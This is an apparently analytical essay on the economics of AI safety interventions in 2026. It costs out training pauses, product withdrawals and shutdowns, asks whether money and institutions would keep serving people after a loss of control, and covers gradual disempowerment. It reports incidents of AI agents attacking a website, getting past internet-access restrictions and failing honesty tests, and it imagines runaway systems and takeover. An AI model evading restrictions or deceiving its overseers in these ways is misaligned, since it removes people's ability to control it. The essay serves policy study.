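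Companies issued $130 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2023 and more than $680 billion in 2026 by October, according to Habertürk. This debt rose from under 6% to about 31% of investment-grade (safer) borrowing by non-financial companies. The Bank of England puts the share at about 8%, but it counts only hyperscalers' debt and compares it with all investment-grade corporate bonds.

### From expected earnings to banks

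Investors pay less for profits they have to wait for. Suppose they discount future profits at 10% a year, and a pause delays all of a company's profits by a year without reducing them. The shares should lose about 9% of their value:

1 − 1/1.10 ≈ 9%

By the same reasoning, a two-week delay would lower the price by less than 0.4%, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes. The fall would be much larger if investors took the pause as a sign that governments would restrict AI for years, or that AI would never earn what companies had promised.

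Companies still owe their debts when their share prices fall. After AI executives called for a slowdown in September, the Swissquote analyst Ipek Ozkardeskaya asked, "Who pays for all that infrastructure?" in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). The answer depends on the contracts. A hyperscaler that has promised to rent a data centre must pay even if it trains nothing there, so its shareholders bear the loss and the lender is safe as long as the hyperscaler can pay. A young AI company that lives on investors' money might stop paying, and the lender would then have a claim on a building full of chips that are losing value.

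Companies often repay old loans by taking out new ones, so a pause in AI could also hurt borrowers that were still making their payments. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports a warning from the rating agency Moody's that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029. A long pause in those years could therefore do more damage than the same pause in 2026.

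Banks would lose money on loans to developers and utilities, and hedge funds that had bought shares with borrowed money might have to sell. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned of such forced sales in November, according to Mint. In July the Bank of England had estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares, if it spread to Britain, could damage British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

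All of this assumes that a training pause reduces spending on computing, which it may not. In Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026), Bank of America analysts still expected strong demand for several years, and Max Kettner of HSBC argued that slower building could eventually make AI companies more profitable. But they were commenting on a slowdown, and a complete stop would strain the financing much more.

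### What markets did during the 2026 incidents

Share prices around the July incident show no clear reaction. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The next day, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, rose 5.2%, and RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Regain Gain Following Upbeat Earnings News* (2026) credited good company results for the wider rally. On 22 July, the S&P 500 slipped 0.1%, and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 7/22/2026* (2026) focused mainly on oil.

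That summer, chip shares were moving so much that a modest reaction would have been hard to see. Avcıoğlu (2026) reported in *US stocks end mixed as oil prices fall, chip shares tumble* that on 28 July the chipmaker Micron fell about 9% and its competitor AMD 8.1%, while investors moved money from fast-growing technology companies into other shares.

The clearest fall in share prices came on Monday 14 September. Over the weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI developers to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2% that day, according to The Straits Times. The chip index closed down 5.9%, but the S&P 500 lost only 0.5% and an index of software companies rose 3.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks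 Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026).

Saudi Arabia had also closed an important oil pipeline after a drone attack, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026) reports that the ten-year US government bond yield briefly reached 5% that day for the first time since 2023. Oil and interest rates probably explain part of the wider fall, but fear of a slowdown in AI spending better explains why chip shares fell so much while software shares rose.

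The fear soon faded. The Business Times' *US stocks* reported that on 22 September the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, closed at a record for the second day running, and the S&P 500 was less than 0.5% below its record of 13 August. On 18 August, after that S&P 500 record, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in part of its training, so neither the pause nor the September warnings had caused a lasting fall in the index.

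Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. Press reports of the pause appeared between 25 and 27 September. American shares rose strongly on Friday the 25th and fell on Monday the 28th. RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Move To The Downside As Treasury Yields Extend Surge* (2026) attributed the fall to oil prices and the highest ten-year yield since 2007. President Trump had just rejected an Iranian proposal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry much of the world's oil. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields, oil prices jump* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia rose 1.68% after its board approved another $150 billion of share buybacks.

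News also broke on the 28th that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it failed safety tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). U.S. shares moved up and down on the 29th and closed slightly lower (dpa-AFX, 2026, *U.S. Stocks Finish Choppy Trading Day Modestly Lower*). The market showed no clear reaction to either the pause or the cancelled release. OpenAI has no listed shares, so any reaction would have had to appear in the prices of its suppliers and investors.

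Bad news about revenue had a more visible effect. On 8 October the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annual revenue was running about $20 billion below earlier estimates. The chip index fell 3.4% and the cloud company Oracle more than 5%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Ends Lower As Report Of Weaker-Than-Expected OpenAI Revenue Drags Chipmakers*. Oil rose about 4% the same day, which may have affected share prices too, so this comparison is also imperfect. Still, the larger reaction is consistent with the fact that a short pause delays profits slightly, while a revenue shortfall may mean that some profits are never earned.

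There is less evidence about bonds. The market reports from those days give no prices for AI companies' bonds, only government bond yields, which were already moving with oil prices and interest rate expectations. iAfrica reported that by November some lenders had become reluctant to finance more AI projects after a fall in share prices, and that companies had shelved some bond sales. Concern about AI companies' prospects drove that fall, so it shows that a drop in AI shares can affect lenders, but not that a safety pause would cause such a drop. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported that even then the effects on other markets were limited, although major share indexes had lost around 4% to 6% over three months.

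### Withdrawing a model people use

The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 made withdrawal a practical concern for companies that build on frontier models. During a suspension, customers don't know whether to wait or switch to another model. A company that uses a model to draft emails can move to a competitor's model in an afternoon, but one that tested a model for months before letting it handle insurance claims would have to repeat much of that testing on the replacement.

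CrowdStrike's failure shows how expensive the sudden loss of widely used software can be. On 19 July 2024 the American security company sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. The airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its loss at about $500 million.

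Withdrawing an AI model would leave customers' computers working, unlike CrowdStrike's update, which disabled them. A bank could still open its files and ask staff to do what the model had done, provided it still employed enough people who knew how. $5.4 billion is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of an ordinary withdrawal, though it might be closer if the model had replaced those staff.

Cloud outages give a lower range of costs. Amazon's outage in October 2025 lasted about 15 hours, and the analytics firm CyberCube estimated the insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. Total losses were higher, because many policies start paying only after an outage has lasted several hours. According to Milliken and Seers, the Bank of England cited recent outages at Microsoft and Google as a reason for financial firms not to rely on one provider of critical software.

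### Turning off computing or the internet

No country has shut down its AI data centres to stop a runaway system, so the closest evidence comes from government internet shutdowns, usually during protests, elections or exams. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution estimated that 81 such shutdowns in 19 countries cost $2.4 billion in the year to June 2016. The research group Top10VPN put the cost of major government internet shutdowns at $7.7 billion in 2024 and $19.7 billion in 2025.

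These estimates mostly come from multiplying a country's daily output by the length of the shutdown and the share of the economy that depends on the internet. Deloitte calculated in 2016 that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. For about 340 million Americans, that gives roughly $800 million a day, or $11 billion over two weeks.

The figure for a modern economy would probably be much higher. Deloitte's estimate is a decade old, and many of the shutdowns in these studies blocked only some services or regions, leaving banks and government offices connected. Losses also grow faster than the length of the shutdown, since a shop without deliveries can sell from stock for a day but not for a fortnight. A prolonged shutdown would also stop many payments.

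Turning everything back on can be difficult. In October 2021 Facebook's engineers accidentally cut its data centres off from the internet, which also disabled the tools they normally used to repair such faults. Some had to travel to the sites, and the outage lasted about six hours. Officials who shut down networks to stop an AI system could lose similar tools while the system kept running on a machine they hadn't reached.

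### A two-week halt in figures

Suppose OpenAI withdraws all its products for two weeks because engineers have found signs that a model is evading control. The company's revenue was running at nearly $50 billion a year at the end of September, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in dpa-AFX's *Dow stabil*, so two weeks' revenue is about $1.9 billion. Suppose also that the products are worth three times their price to customers. The cost to society is then the value customers lose. OpenAI's lost revenue shouldn't be added to it, because customers keep that money.

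Now suppose that without the halt there is a 0.5% chance of a disruption costing $2.2 trillion, as in the mildest case modelled by Lloyd's, and that two weeks of repairs would halve that chance.

Cost of the halt: 3 × $50 billion × 14/365 ≈ $5.8 billion

Expected loss avoided: 0.005 × 0.5 × $2,200 billion = $5.5 billion

The halt narrowly fails the test. If the initial chance of a loss were 1%, the halt would avoid an expected loss of $11 billion and easily pass. If the possible loss were only $30 billion, the halt would cost more than 75 times what it saved. The benefit depends on how much the halt lowers the probability of a loss, so two weeks without repairs would only postpone the loss.

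The same comparison works for a training pause and a shutdown. The costs below are rough assumptions. The pause wastes two weeks of a $20 billion annual computing bill, and the shutdown stops a tenth of America's roughly $30 trillion annual output.

| Two-week halt | Assumed cost | Fall in the chance of a $2.2 trillion loss that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | $0.8 billion | 0.035 percentage points |
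| Withdrawal | $5.8 billion | 0.26 percentage points |
| Shutdown | $115 billion | 5.2 percentage points |

An official could justify a brief training pause on weak evidence, but would need strong evidence of danger to turn off a large part of the country's computing. The table leaves out financial panic, which could make a training pause far more expensive if investors expected it to last.

### Whether dependence makes a halt too costly to order

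A common argument holds that once an economy relies on AI, nobody will dare to switch it off. Companies that have replaced staff with AI agents can't rehire them quickly, and lenders with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake will oppose any order that threatens repayment. A halt becomes more expensive with every year of growth, so officials who hesitate in 2026 will have stronger reasons to hesitate in 2028. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* for November 2026 gives this worry some support. It describes AI financing as "complex, circular and opaque" and warns that recent incidents have shown how hard AI agents are to control. A government might have to order a halt when the financial system is least able to absorb one.

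Dependence on AI raises both the cost of halting it and the damage an accident can do. A runaway agent does more damage in an economy where agents run payrolls than in one where they draft emails. If dependence doubled both the cost of a halt and the loss it could avoid, the case for halting would be as strong as before. A halt becomes harder to justify only if its cost rises faster than that loss, for example because companies have dismissed the people who could do the work by hand.

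A halt is harder to defend politically than on cost-benefit grounds, because people can see what it costs but not the disaster it prevented. If each withdrawal in the example lowered the chance of disaster by just enough to justify its cost, officials would have to order about 380 withdrawals to prevent one disaster on average, and nearly all of them would look like expensive false alarms.

People who favour early halts reply that a halt costs little if companies have practised it and have something else to fall back on. The 2026 pauses support this for training, since OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced models without any clear disturbance in the markets. They provide little evidence about the cost of withdrawals, because customers could keep using products already on sale.

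The evidence on whether practising shutdowns reduces their cost is mixed. After the CrowdStrike failure, Delta took days longer to recover than its main US competitors, which suggests that preparation matters. But Delta blamed CrowdStrike and Microsoft, while Microsoft blamed Delta's ageing systems, so the case doesn't show how much preparation would have saved. A bank that switches off its AI model for one quiet Sunday can test whether the switch works, but not whether its staff could cope for two weeks at the end of the financial year. Practice is also little help in a shutdown if the fallback needs the same network as the AI.

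## Judging whether money would keep its value

Estimates of what a halt would cost are expressed in money, so they assume that money will still buy things afterwards. That assumption is safe for a contained incident and reasonable for a recoverable disruption, but it may fail if people permanently lose control of advanced AI. Nobody has lived through such a loss, so the evidence consists of economic theory, a few laboratory experiments and three places where the institutions behind money failed while people kept trading.

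### Why anyone accepts a banknote

A £10 note has no use of its own, and the Bank of England won't exchange it for gold. Economists call this fiat money. A baker accepts the note, or a payment into her bank account, because she expects the miller to take it from her in turn. In *The institutions of monetary policy*, a lecture he gave as governor of the Bank of England, King (2004) describes this as a network effect, because people are more willing to hold a currency the more that others use it.

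Expectations explain why a currency lasts, but not how it first gained value. Luther and White point out in *Positively Valued Fiat Money after the Sovereign Disappears* that notes must already be worth something before anyone can use them to buy things.

The state can give people a reason to want its money besides the expectation that others will accept it. If it demands taxes in pounds, everyone who owes tax needs pounds. Kovenock and de Vries (2002), in *Fiat Exchange in Finite Economies*, quote Adam Smith's 1776 remark that a prince who required some of his taxes in a certain paper money might give it value. Legal tender laws help in a similar way by making creditors accept the currency.

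### Money with a known last day

Suppose everyone knows that people will use money for the last time on a certain Friday. No seller will accept a note that Friday, because she will never be able to spend it. Sellers know this on Thursday, so they refuse notes then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so money is already worthless today. Economists call this backward induction. The blog post *The Paradox of Fiat Money* (Uneasy Money, 2011) applies it to a literal end of the world, after which nobody would be left to accept a payment.

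The argument holds only if every trader knows the last date, knows that the others know it, and reasons all the way back from it. Notes must also be worthless on that date. If the tax office still accepts them then, people with tax bills will want them, and the backward reasoning cannot start. Camera and Vesely (2007), in *Trading horizons and the value of money*, found that money can also work despite a known last date if what people do now affects which resources are available later.

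People in laboratories don't behave as the argument predicts. In *Playing with Money* (2019), Davis, Korenok and colleagues put players in a queue in which the second could produce something for the first, the third for the second, and so on to a known end. Without money, the players soon stopped producing. When the researchers added a worthless token, the players traded a good deal, although in theory the token should have made no difference. It raised trade more in this game than in two others where money can work in theory, which the researchers found puzzling.

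Backward induction therefore poorly predicts what shoppers would do if they heard the world would end in ten years. It might better predict the behavior of AI systems, which could follow the reasoning further than people do and refuse money that people would still take.

### Why an uncertain date does less harm

Kovenock and de Vries show how uncertainty about when trading will end can help money keep its value. In a circle of traders, each might want something that the next one makes. If one of them finds a banknote, she can use it to buy from her neighbour, who buys from the next trader, and so on until the note has gone almost all the way round. The last seller then offers it to the woman who found it, but she refuses it because trading is over, so he has given up his goods for a piece of paper.

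Say that a trader's position is worth 10 if he keeps his own goods, 12 if he sells them and spends the note, and 6 if he is stuck with it. If the traders know their places, the last seller refuses the note, so the one before him refuses it too, and nobody trades. Now suppose that only the finder knows where the chain began. In a circle of eleven, each of the other ten has a one-in-ten chance of being last, so accepting the note is worth:

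0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 6 = 11.4

That is more than 10, so he accepts. Money can work only in a circle of at least 1 + (12 − 6)/(12 − 10) = 4 traders. A modern economy has millions, and hardly anyone knows where a banknote goes two purchases later. This uncertainty makes it possible for money to keep its value but doesn't guarantee it, because with the same numbers everyone could also refuse the note, expecting the others to refuse it.

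The same reasoning applies to a yearly risk. Suppose there is a 1% annual hazard of an event that makes money worthless. A baker who spends her takings within a week faces a risk of about 0.02%. If a loaf costs her £8 in ingredients and effort and sells for £10, she should keep selling until the chance of money failing that week reaches 20%. Someone saving for thirty years is worse off, because the chance that the money fails before she retires is about 26%:

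1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

A small hazard would therefore damage pensions and long-term contracts well before it stopped anyone buying bread. (What the risk of extinction does to interest rates is a separate matter.)

Davis and colleagues explain that if traders know of a final date by which money will have become worthless, the backward reasoning applies, even if money may become worthless at random before then. *The value of money*, a chapter of an online textbook, therefore slightly overstates the case in holding that uncertainty about the date is enough to keep money in use. Nobody knows of such a final date for a loss of control over AI, but an AI system that controlled most production could create one by announcing the day on which it would stop accepting dollars.

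### The Somali shilling after 1991

Somalia's government collapsed in January 1991, when President Siad Barre fled the capital, and looters wrecked the central bank. Nobody was left to collect taxes in shillings or make creditors accept the currency, but people kept using it. On 31 March 1992, a dollar cost 3,800 shillings.

Luther and White attribute this to habit. The notes had circulated for almost thirty years with few changes in their design. Every trader had seen others accept them the day before and knew the others had seen the same, and no other money stood out as a replacement. Two breakaway governments may later have given the shilling some support, so Luther and White rely only on the periods from January to May 1991 and from January 1995 to August 1998. They conclude that a currency may need a state to launch it but can survive without one.

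The Somali shilling survived, but it lost much of its value. Without a central bank, anyone who could hire a printer could make shillings. The faction leader Mohamed Farah Aideed ordered about 165 billion of them from a Canadian company in 1996. According to Mises Wiki's *Somali shilling*, a 1,000-shilling note cost about 3 US cents to print and import. Its value fell by two-thirds, from about 12 cents in 1997 to about 4 cents in late 2001, when forgery stopped being especially profitable and prices stabilized. *Money without a Government* cites a later *Financial Times* report that up to 98% of local banknotes were fake.

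The shilling kept some value because counterfeiters had to pay for paper and ink. Bank entries have no such cost, so an AI system that could credit accounts at will could create any sum for free. In Kovenock and de Vries's model, nobody accepts money if everyone knows that others can counterfeit it perfectly.

A loss of control could also weaken the habit of accepting an old currency. Somalis mostly traded with other Somalis who also remembered using theirs. If AI systems ran the farms and warehouses, they might accept the old currency only as long as it served their purposes.

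### The "Swiss dinar" in northern Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi government lost control of the country's Kurdish north. In May 1993 the central bank withdrew the 25-dinar note and gave people three weeks to exchange it for a new, badly printed one with Saddam Hussein's face on it. People in the north could not exchange theirs and went on using the old notes, which they called Swiss dinars because the printing plates came from Switzerland. No government backed these notes, and nobody had issued any since 1989.

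In the south, the government printed money to cover its deficits. Cash in circulation rose from 22 billion dinars at the end of 1991 to 584 billion four years later, and prices rose by about 250% a year. By the time Saddam fell in 2003, one Swiss dinar was worth about 300 of the dinars his government had printed.

Scarcity explains much of that gap, but not why the Swiss dinar tripled in value against the US dollar, from about 18 to the dollar in May 2002 to about 6 a year later. King attributes the rise to politics. As war approached, people expected the north to stay out of Saddam's hands and a new authority to honour the notes. They were right, and in July 2003 the occupying powers announced a new currency and set one Swiss dinar equal to 150 Saddam dinars.

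The exchange ran until 15 January 2004, so everybody knew the last day the old notes would be valid. The notes kept their value because holders could swap them for something else, and a known end date makes a currency worthless only when nothing replaces it.

In Iraq, people could reasonably bet that a future government would want their support. After lasting disempowerment, savers could only hope that the AI systems in charge would redeem their money, and no court could force those systems to do so. The Swiss dinar rose because people expected a new institution, which suggests that a currency could also lose value early, once people expect the institution behind it to fail.

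### Ireland without its main banks

A pay dispute shut most of Ireland's banking system in May 1970, though the state was never in danger. The main banks reopened in mid-November and needed until early 1971 to work through the backlog. In the meantime people paid each other by cheque, and the recipients kept the cheques until a bank could process them. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016) reports an estimate of ten million such cheques, worth more than £3,000 million. Publicans were good judges of who would pay. One near Dublin, who held cheques for thousands of pounds, accepted them only from his regulars.

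Krueger (2018), in *Money and Credit*, lists other things that helped. Some smaller banks stayed open, and people had seen the closure coming and withdrawn cash. Most manufacturers and builders already paid wages in cash, and British pounds, which were worth the same as Irish ones, came into wider use. Krueger doubts that the arrangement could have lasted much longer, because every cheque was a loan with no repayment date and unpaid cheques kept piling up.

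Economists disagree about how much Ireland's bank closures harmed the economy, even when they cite the same 1978 study by Antoin Murphy. Norman and Zimmerman report that Murphy found no evidence of harm to retail sales in 1970, while Krueger reports significant falls in two months out of seven. Horgan, Kenny and Lennard, in *Banks and the Economy*, say that Murphy found sales significantly below what he would otherwise have expected. Their own work concerns a three-month closure in 1966, when economic growth fell to 0.8% after averaging 4% over the previous five years. They accept that other shocks may have contributed. They object to the popular story that Ireland "survived" without banks, because its economy had been thriving before the closure.

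People accepted the cheques because nobody doubted that the banks were solvent, and everyone expected the records locked inside to be intact. Even so, being unable to reach the records caused trouble. The ownership registers for some British government bonds were in the Bank of Ireland's vaults, and without them the British Treasury couldn't be sure whom to pay. One bondholder wrote in August that he faced a summons for unpaid local taxes because his dividends hadn't come.

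If an AI system had been altering the records, people would have had reason to fear the reopening, when they would learn what they owned. People today would also have less to fall back on. A failed card payment doesn't leave a shopkeeper with a cheque he can keep, and an online seller can't judge strangers the way a publican can judge his regulars.

### Deposits, cash, gold and cryptocurrency

The Irish closures also show how much of the money supply consists of bank entries. According to Horgan and colleagues, Murphy calculated that the money supply, meaning cash plus bank deposits, fell by more than 80% in each strike, even though paper money was far more important then than it is now. After a loss of control over AI, a saver's ability to spend would depend on the kind of money she held and on how severe the loss of control was.

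| Class | Deposits | Cash | Gold | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained incident | Some payments arrive late | Works normally | Keeps its value | Works normally unless the incident hits a trading site |
| Recoverable disruption | Out of reach until banks repair their records | Works, but runs short | Keeps its value, but few shops take it | Works where there is power and a network |
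| Lasting disempowerment | Worth whatever the AI systems honour | May work between people | May work between people, and has industrial uses | Records may survive, but sellers may not want it |
| Extinction | No owners | No owners | No owners | No owners |

In a recoverable disruption, deposit insurance would help only once someone had established each customer's balance, because the insurer uses the bank's own records to work out what it owes. Cash avoids that problem, but a central bank needs commercial banks to distribute it. While Ireland's main banks were shut in 1970, the central bank had no practical way to get more notes to the public.

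People have often gone back to precious metals when institutions were weak. *Compute As Money*, an essay on whether computing power could become a currency, mentions China's return to silver after the Qing dynasty fell and the gold-backed currency that Zimbabwe introduced in 2024. Gold is therefore sensible to own if one government fails and people still want gold. It protects less well against lasting disempowerment, because an owner needs someone to stop others taking it, and AI systems might value it only as a material for electronics.

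A cryptocurrency keeps its records on many computers, so an error at one bank can't corrupt them. But its users need electricity and an internet connection, and shutting down the internet to stop a runaway agent would cut them off too. An AI agent can also hold cryptocurrency without a bank account, so it is the form of money a runaway system could most easily use. A limit on the number of coins would protect savers from inflation, but a warehouse owner could still refuse to accept them.

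### Whether an economy run by AI would need money

Jean-Pierre Landau, an economist at Sciences Po in Paris, thinks money might disappear altogether. *Will Artificial Intelligence kill off money?* starts from the freedom money gives its holders to decide alone what to buy, when and from whom. Landau then imagines an AI system with complete information and unlimited processing power. It could compare millions of ways to run the economy, choose the one it preferred and allocate goods and incomes accordingly. Money would no longer be needed, because machines would keep accounts with one another, contracts would be enforced automatically and nobody would default. Landau concludes that the best sign of an AI takeover would be money becoming irrelevant.

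The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won't Make Money Obsolete* argues that abundance changes which things are scarce but doesn't end scarcity. Cheap AI would not create more land in the middle of Tokyo or more hours in a surgeon's day, and electricity and computing power would still run short at busy times. Without prices, these would have to be rationed through queues and quotas. The article also argues that complex economies create new risks, which people need money to insure against.

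This is a good answer to anyone who thinks abundance will make money pointless, but it doesn't quite answer Landau. His planner could do the rationing itself, and he assumes the uncertainty doesn't exist. That assumption is the weak part of his case, because a planner would have to know what millions of people want, and people often find that out only when they have to choose.

Other critics of the idea that money will vanish point to the number of AI systems. One system in charge of everything could give orders instead of trading. Many systems with different owners or aims would each control things the others wanted, so they would have to trade. Trade requires prices, but it doesn't always require money. In the model Davis and colleagues use, people can manage without money if everyone can see all past dealings. They supply those who have supplied others and cut off those who haven't. Money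 becomes necessary when each trader sees only his own dealings. King refers to a similar theory, in which people use money because they don't know whether a stranger pays his debts.

Whether money would survive depends on what the AI systems know about each other. If they shared one record that all of them trusted, they could trade on credit instead. But rivals have good reasons to hide information, so money would be more likely to survive among many AI systems than Landau's single planner suggests.

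The money in use might not be dollars or pounds. *Compute As Money* considers computing power as an alternative, since advanced AI could turn it into almost any service. Chips would make a bad currency because they differ in quality, wear out and are hard to move or divide. Credits for time on a cloud service would work better, although one provider might not accept another's. The essay suggests that computing power may end up more like oil or gold, a commodity that everyone wants and that could perhaps back a currency.

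Landau's warning sign might also not appear. AI systems might find pounds convenient and keep using them long after people had lost any say over the economy. If AI systems came to spend nine pounds for every pound that people spent, people could afford only about a tenth of whatever was in fixed supply, such as land, even if pounds were still accepted everywhere and a shirt cost less than ever.

### What a central bank could still control

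A central bank slows inflation mainly by raising interest rates, so that people and companies borrow and spend less. This works on spenders who borrow in the currency, or who save in it and care how much interest they earn.

An AI agent that shops for a household would fit into this system easily. If the mortgage payment goes up, the agent has less to spend. Policy might work faster, because an agent could compare savings accounts every morning.

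A system that earned its own income and decided what to do with it would be harder for a central bank to influence. If it made a 30% annual return on new data centres and paid for them out of its earnings, a rise in interest rates from 4% to 6% would give it little reason to stop building. Homeowners would face the same rise and are much more sensitive to it, so rates high enough to slow the system might bankrupt them first.

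The bank couldn't rely on announcements either. In SUERF's *Monetary policy in a world of radical uncertainty*, King mocks the idea that inflation stays low because a central bank says it will, naming it after Canute, the king who ordered back the tide. Promises work when people believe that the bank can and will act on them. In September 1998 Brazil raised its interest rate from 20% to 40% to defend its exchange rate, but traders became more convinced that it would give up, because they knew voters wouldn't tolerate rates that high. It gave up in January 1999. AI traders would probably notice just as quickly if a rate were too painful to keep.

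If AI instead made most goods much cheaper, the central bank might cut its rate to zero and still need to do more, as happened in Japan from 1999. King argues that a central bank with rates at zero can no longer act alone, because the finance ministry can undo its work by changing which bonds the government sells. Monetary policy would then depend on whether the government could still make and carry out decisions.

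In economic models that Luther and White review, a government can determine which money people use if it accounts for a large enough share of trade, though how large depends on the alternatives. If a government does 40% of a country's spending, and trade among machines then grows to nine times the size of everything else, the government's share falls to 4%. Habit might keep the machines using its currency, as it kept Somalis using shillings, but the government would have much less power to make them use it.

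The central bank would still decide how much money to create and who could hold an account with it. It could refuse to settle payments for an AI system that ignored the rules, which would hurt any system that needed pounds to buy land or pay people. This threat would weaken as AI systems bought more from each other and settled those payments in some other way.

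## Judging whether institutions would still serve people

A central bank whose interest rates no longer affected the economy would still have its staff and legal powers. Tax offices, courts and parliaments could also keep operating while doing little for people. How likely this is depends on why institutions serve people now. No one has observed a state that could do without its population, so the evidence consists of arguments, a tax model fitted to European data, the record of countries that depend on oil revenue, and a few historical episodes.

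### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in six steps that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system rebels.

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, by voting, shopping, striking and boycotting. Institutions also need people's work, taxes and consent, so they have to keep people healthy, educated and fairly willing.
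3. If AI does the work, institutions lose that need. Deliberate steering weakens too, because a strike achieves little when the employer can do without the strikers, and a boycott achieves little when the boycotters have no money.
4. Some institutions already profit from harming people, for example by selling addictive products. AI systems may pursue those profits more effectively than people do.
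5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others. A company that gains by replacing staff can spend the gains on lobbying for rules that let it replace more.
6. If the economy, the state and culture all drift the same way, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The economy depends heavily on people. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of American GDP and pay for work at around 60%. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages and with them most of their ability to buy what companies produce.

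Institutions could stop serving people without anyone wanting that outcome. Governments, like firms, face competitive pressure to take people out of decisions, because they fear falling behind states that automate their ministries and armies. Culture could add to this pressure if people who get their news and companionship from AI see little wrong with handing it more decisions. Until now, a harmful ideology that ruined its followers eventually ran out of them, but that limit would not apply to ideas that AI systems spread among themselves.

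People might still live comfortably after losing control of advanced AI. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, they grow richer while their share of wealth and decision-making shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, even though the economy is booming.

The argument depends heavily on its second step, and the historical evidence for that step is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments educated their workforces and gave way to democracies about two generations later. But a state that needs people doesn't always treat them well. Agustina Paglayan's 2022 study of early public schooling, which they also cite, found that governments expanded primary schools after civil wars largely to teach obedience. Qatar and the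 United Arab Emirates depend on foreign workers, who make up most of their populations, but give them no vote.

States also look after people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet European governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care. Pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so this spending suggests that votes and sympathy influence governments. It can't show whether that influence would be enough to keep states looking after people in a country where hardly anybody worked.

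### What each institution needs from people

Governments that rely on taxes need people to earn, spend and mostly pay willingly. They therefore have a reason to keep people healthy and skilled, because sick or untrained workers pay less tax. If a government let its schools and hospitals decline and its revenue didn't fall, that reason would be weakening. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that statisticians measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, which could reveal the change earlier.

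Courts need judges, clerks and bailiffs, any of whom can refuse to take part in something outrageous. Courts also need the public to obey most rulings voluntarily. One warning sign would be judges who sign AI-drafted rulings and rarely change them. Another would be laws so complicated that even lawyers can't use them without AI. Property law could still be in force at that point, but a woman who lost her house through a wrong entry in the land register might find nobody able to explain the decision or reverse it.

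Companies need staff, customers and investors. Shareholders can dismiss directors, and British law requires every company to have at least one human director. That requirement offers little protection if the director approves whatever the company's AI proposes. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore track how many major corporate decisions AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. It would also help to know what share of sales goes to other AI-run companies, since a firm that sells only to machines has no commercial reason to care what people want.

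Most rich countries fund state pensions largely from current workers' contributions, so if wages shrink, pensions must shrink too or be funded from another source. A pension scheme that holds shares and bonds could do very well if AI made companies more profitable, provided companies kept paying dividends and courts enforced shareholders' rights. The first sign of trouble might be AI-run companies spending all their profits on expansion year after year, even though pension funds voted for dividends.

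Elections depend on officials, police officers and soldiers accepting the result. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces did not fire. A month later the Berlin Wall was open. An automated force might have fired. One sign that governments needed people's consent less would be that policies stayed the same when governments changed, because ministers of every party followed the same AI advice. Another would be that police systems could stop protests before they began.

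No single sign would show whether institutions still served people. The economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that labour's share of corporate income fell by about five percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012, but people did not lose control of their governments as a result. Several signs appearing together would be much more worrying.

### A public budget as wages shrink

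The tax system is the easiest of these institutions to quantify. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how AI would affect public budgets in the European Union, where governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital, such as profits and rent. In 2023, wages were 51.9% of the value the EU economy produced. Governments took 37% of wages and 19.6% of capital income, and they added 19.6%, coincidentally the same rate, to the price of private consumption. Public services such as health care, education and defence made up 18.3% of output, and the model treats the remaining 81.7% as private consumption.

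For every €100 the economy produces, revenue is then:

0.37 × wages + 0.196 × (100 − wages) + 0.196 × private consumption

The scenarios that Bastani and colleagues consider go only as far as machines taking over another 10% of tasks. The table below extends the calculation to larger falls in wages, keeping tax rates and the share of public services unchanged. In the last row, AI systems also account for nine-tenths of private spending, which goes to their own projects and isn't covered by any consumption tax.

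| Euros per €100 of output | Wages | Tax on wages | Tax on capital income | Tax on consumption | Total | Shortfall |
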